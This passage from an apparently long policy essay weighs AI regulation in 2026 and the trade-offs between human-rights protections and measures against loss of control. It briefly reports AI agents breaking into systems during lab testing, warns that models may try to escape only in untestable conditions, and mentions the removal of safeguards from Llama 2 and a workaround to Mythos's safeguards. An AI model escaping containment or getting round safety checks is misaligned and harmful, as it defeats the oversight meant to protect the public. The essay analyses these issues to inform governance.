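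The official reason was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply and many countries had not set up their regulators. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline supports the claim about standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026. In a June essay, Amodei described political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*.

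The delay may last longer for existing systems. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The AI Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such older systems comply. An agency that buys a biased fraud-detection model next year could therefore use it for years before the Act requires it to do anything about the bias, although discrimination and data protection law would still apply.

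The same EU regulation also strengthened one protection by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general products as well as "nudifier" apps, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could use the same wording for models that help people make pathogens. That wording would work less well for loss of control, because a model may try to escape only in circumstances that no tester can reproduce.

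The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to inspect these models and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the agents' break-ins as the first test of those powers. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October.

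No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that proceedings could open that month or in January, and that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers who spoke to the press in October doubted that the Act covered them. Stanciuc wrote that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because developers test models before release and with the safeguards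 off, which is when a dangerous model is most likely to escape.

### International agreements

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation whose court decided the Swiss climate case, has written the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed. Signing does not oblige a country to carry it out, and the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It requires governments to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether to ban particular uses. But each country may choose how to apply it to private companies, and it exempts national security. The convention would suit the benefits case well, but it offers little for frontier AI because the developers are companies and it also excludes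 most research and development.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that cover a wider subject but cannot issue binding orders. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners that the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies exclude military AI. The panel could still help with both dangers. Judges might eventually rely on its findings about loss of control, as they rely on the IPCC's findings about climate change, and it could settle arguments about how often benefits software discriminates.

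The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed at its launch in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include threats to human rights, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and threats to survival, such as systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot switch off. Türk was still asking for such an agreement in September 2026, and less than four weeks remain before the deadline.

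### The White House accord and the American states

In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the accord includes outside auditors. The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Until it does, a company that ignores an auditor risks embarrassment but no fine. The accord would not help someone whom a state agency has falsely accused of fraud.

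American states have passed binding laws, but most address only one of the two dangers. California's frontier AI law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to address discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and public services, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect, as the EU later did with its high-risk duties.

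The federal government has tried to override such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress to set a single national standard. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. The White House (2026) later published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July.

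Under the executive order, the proposal should not override state laws on child safety or on how states buy and use AI. If Congress followed that outline, a state could still restrict its own benefits software but might lose its law on frontier developers. This would be the opposite of the EU's arrangement, where the frontier rules are in force but the rules for benefits software are not yet in force.

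### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

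His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

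Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He still thought stopping altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will be safe, even if AI does most of the safety research. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had not thought so in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then.

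Only some of this would reduce harms to human rights. Embedded evaluators could notice a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a slower pace would give legislators more time to decide how to use AI. But even a complete halt to frontier training would not have affected the Dutch benefits software.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but objected that the industry should not police itself. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish the bank. He is right about a voluntary arrangement, and his point supports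 the part of Amodei's plan that asks governments to make other companies follow.

Competition law complicates the second step because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. AI companies have asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request a ruse and proposes another way to organise the safety talks. If a regulator set the speed limit, the companies wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves.

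### The case against new rules

Some lawyers think Europe already has too many rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. On this view, the EU should have cut the duties instead of postponing them. The missing standards support Raposo's argument, since a small company cannot follow standards that do not exist. They are a weaker argument against duties that need no technical standard, such as telling people that software has singled them out.

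Another argument is that existing law is enough, but the Dutch and Australian scandals suggest that this is true only if victims can see how a system has treated them, which may require new rules. Much less existing law covers loss of control. Hacking is a crime, but ordinary criminal law sets no standard for how well a company must contain a model before anything has gone wrong.

The usual argument against restricting frontier AI is foreign competition. Amodei made it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His September plan only partly answers this argument, because its third step depends on the agreement with those countries that he had thought nobody could enforce. The argument is strong against a long unilateral pause, but it has little force against reporting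 and whistleblower rules, which cost a company far less than training a model, and none against rules for benefits offices.

A last objection is that fifty states may pass fifty different laws. That is a reasonable argument for replacing them with a federal law, but not for overriding them while no federal law exists, as the Senate considered doing in 2025.

### Can people who disagree back the same law?

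In a 2021 paper, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, two people can both vote for a law that requires incident reports, even though one might want the reports to help find discrimination and the other to help find escaped AI agents.

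On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium, and the Senate's version would have withheld federal money from states that enforced such laws. Civil rights groups and organisations worried about catastrophic risk both objected, as did child-safety campaigners, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties.

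The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, to cut it to five years. She then withdrew her support, partly because she wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. The senators also only had to agree that states should be free to legislate, not on what any law should contain.

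California's Senate Bill 1047 went further, and the coalition split over it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had its own reasons for wanting AI companies controlled. But Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he criticized it for regulating models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

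Lofgren and Newsom cited harms to rights as a reason to reject a bill about catastrophe. Both also had technology companies among their constituents, so concern about rights may not have been their only reason. They could make this argument because the bill offered nothing to people who cared mainly about discrimination. The frontier AI law that Newsom signed a year later still offered those people little, but it mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing, and Anthropic endorsed it.

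The European cases fit the same pattern. Campaigners for rights and for safety could all support a Code of Practice until its drafters had to choose which risks companies must address, at which point Reporters Without Borders left. Members of the European Parliament who disagreed about much else backed a ban on nudifier apps, but in the same vote they delayed the duties that would protect benefit claimants. The coalition seems to hold when a law opens companies and agencies to inspection, bans something that shocks nearly everyone, or stops others from blocking regulation. It is much less reliable when legislators have to decide which danger gets priority for deadlines, inspectors and funding.

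## Can measures against one danger make the other worse?

A law against one danger can make the other worse. If a state reads everyone's messages to catch a terrorist who is making a pathogen, it violates the privacy of millions of innocent people and acquires a tool that a later dictator could use to stay in power. Better drafting would remove some of these conflicts, but not those in which the measure works only by doing the thing that causes the harm.

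### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks we were lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

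Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make it extremely likely that civilisation is devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output halves for more than a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

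AI might produce a black ball by enabling any determined beginner to make a pandemic pathogen. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die, so states would have to catch them while they were preparing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers send police or a drone when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

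Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. One in a million would be 8,300 people worldwide. If the system caught them all but also flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 8.3 million innocent people, a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

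The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), wrote that a mass surveillance programme interferes with privacy by existing, whether or not anyone looks at the data. It added that such a programme can be arbitrary, and so unlawful, even with a legitimate aim and a clear legal basis.

The political objection is at least as serious, and Bostrom concedes much of it. Total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else "blandly conventional". A system that detects every preparation for an attack would detect plans for protests too. If surveillance cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would have to reject it, even if they cared only about existential risk.

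Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter defends Bostrom against critics who think he simply recommends mass surveillance. Bostrom claims only that such surveillance may be necessary if some technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. He does not say whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. If the threat were a pathogen, fast vaccines and good protective equipment might save people without surveillance.

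Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Such measures work as long as attackers need something scarce, so preventing attacks inherently conflicts with privacy only when they don't.

So far, people who want to misuse the most capable AI usually have to go through the company that runs it, so the company can check them instead of the state checking everyone. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says that some users must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A spokesperson said that a related change to the company's privacy policy affected only a small group whose accounts it had flagged, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But the help page describes wider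 use, including in routine checks and for access to certain capabilities. Such checks tend to spread, which is a reason to set their limits in law.

### Licences and trusted partners

Licensing lets only a few people use a dangerous model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

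Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic released Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

The order may have kept a powerful hacking tool from criminals and foreign spies. It also let officials decide, by letter to a single company, who could use one of the world's most capable models. A government could use the same power to reward its friends. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

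Published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal to a court would remove much of the scope for favouritism. Power would still be concentrated, because a licence protects people only if not everyone can get one. Licensing can't avoid this part of the conflict. Governments can reduce the danger but not remove it, by supervising the licence holders and letting courts supervise the government.

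Emergency powers raise the same problem. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that compulsory kill switches would be backdoors and would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a spare key for investigators. O'Grady's comparison is convincing for a switch that outsiders can reach remotely, but less so for a rule that a company must be able to stop its own servers. Under either design, a minister could switch off a model that journalists or the opposition relied on, unless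 a judge had to approve the order.

### Models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then cannot watch what people do with the model or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a published model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, no later law could recall every copy, so any limit would have to apply before release.

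But the features that make these models hard to control also protect people's rights. A clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and no government can cut the clinic off, as the US government in effect cut off Fable's users. Researchers can examine the weights for bias, and programmers can adapt the model to a language that large companies ignore. Few poorer countries could afford to train a replacement. A ban might also restrict expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech, though it is less clear that weights, which are billions of numbers nobody can read, communicate ideas.

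American policy has mostly avoided restricting open models. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if the developer had not published them (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A company could have published such weights worldwide without permission, even though it needed permission to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

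Better design can remove part of this conflict. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material, though it could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt. This approach is less promising for hacking, because a programmer needs to know about software flaws to fix them. When honest users also need the skills that make a model dangerous, a government has to choose between restricting those users and accepting the misuse.

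### Waiting for cures

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Amodei, who now wants AI companies to slow down, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If he was right, the extra year or two he wants to spend on safety will delay new treatments, and some people will die who would otherwise have been saved.

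If a two-year delay held back treatments that would have saved a million people, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points to save as many lives on average. The million people would still die if researchers learned nothing useful in those two years.

The right to benefit from science does not entitle anyone to the fastest possible research. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant wrote in 2020 that states should take precautions when science might cause unacceptable harm. Patients also wait for treatments that have already been invented to reach them. Doctors in rich countries had effective drug combinations against HIV from 1996, yet only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment at the end of 2003. A government that slowed frontier AI could still bring many people the benefits of science sooner by paying to distribute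 existing tools.

A narrowly written limit would avoid much of the conflict. For example, a limit on training frontier models would not affect the software that helped Swedish doctors find breast cancers, which is not a frontier model. But if the most valuable cures require AI that can plan and run research by itself, they depend on the same abilities that make loss of control possible, and any limit that blocked those abilities would also block the cures.

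### When protecting rights hinders safety

Privacy rules can hinder the search for dangerous users. When the US government asked for comments on identity checks for cloud customers, many respondents wanted better access to records of who had registered internet domains. These records had become harder to access since the EU adopted its data protection law, according to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Legislators can largely solve this by letting investigators request particular records for serious crimes.

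The technical version of this problem is harder to solve. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) describes "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for a cloud company to look at its customers' data. A hospital might want this protection, but so might someone training a model to design weapons.

Duties to disclose could also spread dangerous knowledge. In Bostrom's imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, which would spread the secret. An AI company faces a similar choice if it discovers how to make its model design a pathogen and the law requires it to publish its test results. It could give regulators the full report and the public a summary, much as security researchers often tell a software company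 about a flaw before they tell everyone else. The public would then have to trust the regulator more. Victims of present harms rarely need such sensitive information. For example, the state can show a parent why it accused them of fraud without revealing anything dangerous.

Finally, rules for today's systems could overload regulators. The EU's AI Office, which now deals with both dangers, might get thousands of complaints about fake nude pictures, while a missing safeguard in a laboratory may produce none until something escapes. If the office handled complaints in the order they arrived, it might never get to the laboratory. Fees from AI companies could pay for more staff, as fees from drug companies have helped pay for American drug reviews since 1992.

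### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that governments could find out who is doing it from the companies that rent out the machines. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Several proposals would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks already do.

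| | Narrow proposal (2023) | US government proposal (2024) | Broad proposal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Buyers of very large amounts of computing | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Buyers above a set amount of computing |
| Information collected | Identity and size of the order | Identity, contact and payment details, and internet addresses | Identity, project plans and logs of all use |
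| Further duty | No access to code or data | Report foreigners who train certain large models | Refuse large amounts of computing to unverified users |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the broad version, which would let governments tie the checks to licences or a pause. The American proposal was still not final in May 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks. But in January the United States made similar checks a condition for exporting certain advanced chips to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). The importer must also screen out banned users who might rent the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

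A government that wanted such checks would have to prove that they pass all four parts of the human rights test for limits on privacy. The closest precedent is *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), in which customers challenged a German law that made phone companies record the identity of anyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law by six votes to one, and Vermeulen (2020) agreed with the majority.

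The main evidence on whether a scheme is lawful is the text of the law, which must be public and precise about who has to identify themselves, what the company records, how long it keeps the records and who may see them. A scheme that officials imposed by private letter, like June's order to Anthropic, would probably fail this test. The law or published rules would also have to state the amount of computing that triggers a check.

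Checks on large training runs must serve a legitimate aim, and national security and the protection of life both qualify. A government would need evidence that such runs can produce dangerous models, such as test results or the break-ins of July 2026, but it would not have to prove that extinction is likely. The checks would be much harder to defend if documents showed that their real purpose was to protect domestic companies from competition.

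The checks are necessary only if they have some chance of working and no less intrusive measure could do the job. Some commenters on the American proposal thought it would be ineffective because skilled attackers know how to avoid identification. A buyer could set up a front company, or divide a $140 million order among ten cloud companies. Investigators could test the checks by posing as buyers. If 80 of 100 fake companies got through, the government would have a weak case for the checks unless it could fix the weaknesses, for example by having cloud companies compare large orders.

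The government would also have to explain why existing records aren't enough. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses and card details, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), though they may not verify the names. A bill described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This would burden honest customers less, but a company given a false name may have nothing useful to report.

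**Is it proportionate?** In the German case, the companies stored names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, but not the content of calls or people's locations. The Court considered this a limited interference, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *The storage of personal data by telecommunications companies*. It also noted that the law contained further safeguards and that people could ask independent data protection bodies to review the authorities' requests. The narrow proposal should pass this test more easily than the German law because it affects far fewer people, and a customer who spends $140 million is almost certainly a company.

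The broad proposal is much harder to justify, because logs of everything a customer does can reveal trade secrets and the subjects of a journalist's research. The American proposal's weakness is that a student in Nairobi renting one small server would have to prove their identity, but an American training a frontier model would not. The UN human rights office says that privacy protections apply regardless of nationality.

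Safeguards matter as much as the list of data. According to the applicants' figures in the judgment published by BAILII, a legal database, German authorities' automated queries covered 26.6 million sets of data in 2008 and 34.8 million in 2015. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the country's military regime makes people link every phone number to an identity card and a photograph of their face, with no independent oversight. Records can also be stolen. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, cites the theft in November 2026 of data on about 1.2 million people from a single server in Belgium. A law on computing should therefore forbid other uses of the records, require a court order to see them and set a date for deleting them.

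Even a well-designed scheme stays narrow only while dangerous models are expensive to train. If better methods cut the necessary computing a thousandfold, training an equally capable model would cost about $140,000, and the checks would have to cover universities and small companies. If the cost fell another thousandfold, to $140, the state would have to check almost everyone who rents a computer.
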